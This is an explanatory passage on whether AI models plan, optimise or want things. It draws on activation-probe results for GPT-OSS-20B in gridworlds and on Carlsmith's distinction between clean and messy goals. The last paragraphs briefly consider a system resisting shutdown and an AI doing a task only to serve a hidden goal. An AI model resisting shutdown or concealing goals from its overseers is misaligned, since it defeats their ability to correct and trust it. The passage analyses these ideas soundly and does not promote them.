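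The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key works partly as a cue, much as a familiar lever does for an overtrained rat. But the model ignored the useless key in 83 per cent of the runs without a door, so the cue influenced its behaviour but did not fully determine it. In open ground, about half of all random moves would also bring the model closer to the key, so the figure of three-quarters is less striking.

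Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid. They were good at locating the model and the goal approximately, but they placed walls less reliably. A nonlinear probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear one identified only 39 per cent on 11 × 11 grids. After the model had reasoned in writing, the map was harder to recover and the next move was easier to predict.

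The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the decoded map and found that, on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so many mistakes would be right by chance even on an inaccurate map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, with averages across grid sizes of about 87 per cent and 82.5 per cent.

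Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. It predicted the next move correctly in 42 per cent of cases before the reasoning and 66 per cent after it. So the activations contain some information about later moves, but mostly about the next one. Changing the activations to move the represented goal or agent affected the model's actions only when the researchers intervened in every layer at once. They consider the causal role of these representations an open question, so the evidence that the model plans internally is much weaker than it is for Sokoban.

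### Rules, optimisation, plans and wants

The evidence needed depends on which word an observer uses.

| Description | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a rule | It acts in the same way even when the consequences change | An agent that gathers poisonous food |
| It optimises | It gets close to the best result for a stated goal and horizon in many situations | A chess endgame table |
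| It plans | It predicts and compares outcomes when it acts, and altering the comparison alters its choice | A chess search program |
| It wants something | It keeps pursuing the same outcome in new situations and by new means | A person looking for food |

"Optimises" is the easiest term to misuse, because people apply it both to an agent that searches for good actions and to one whose stored actions happen to be good. A claim that an agent optimises has to state the goal and horizon, or it would also be true of the always-gatherer. A claim that an agent plans requires evidence from inside the agent or its code, because behaviour alone cannot rule out a stored policy. GPT-OSS-20B comes close to optimising for the goal square on easy grids, but the study does not establish that it plans.

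Saying that a program "wants to win" is harmless as shorthand for a prediction. "Wants" becomes a stronger claim when someone uses it to predict behaviour far from anything observed, for example that a system would resist being switched off. Success at one task is poor evidence for such a prediction. Carlsmith describes a cautious observer who says "It's a policy", accepting that a model reliably gets high reward in training but making no claim about what it would pursue elsewhere.

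Carlsmith also distinguishes between clean and messy goal-directedness. In the clean kind, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, such as a model of the world and an ability to work out means to an end. In the messy kind, the pursuit emerges from a tangle of local rules, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs.

If a program farms a field by planning, a programmer can redirect everything it does by changing the reward for a harvest in its code. Another program might farm successfully by following dozens of separate rules, such as planting after rain and gathering when the store is low. No single number in that program represents the harvest, so a programmer who wanted it to farm for something else would have to rewrite many of the rules.

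Carlsmith relates messiness to "sphex-ish" behaviour, which looks purposeful until a small change in circumstances shows that it is a fixed routine. A dung beetle, for example, will try to plug its nest even when it has no ball of dung. He treats this as a matter of degree and puts people in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also take a cookie from a jar without having decided to. Local rules can even work better. A trader with good instincts for the bond market may outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in another market.

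Messy agents can still pursue outcomes effectively, but their goals and abilities may be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable workers on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is an animal rights advocate who took the job to earn money for animal charities. The advocate will probably do it worse despite trying hard, because compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. If AI systems are like this, one that did a task only to serve a hidden goal might do it worse than one trained simply to do the task. Carlsmith also suggests that hiding a goal requires cleaner goal-directedness than most tasks do, because the system has to drop its usual behaviour whenever that behaviour stops serving the goal.
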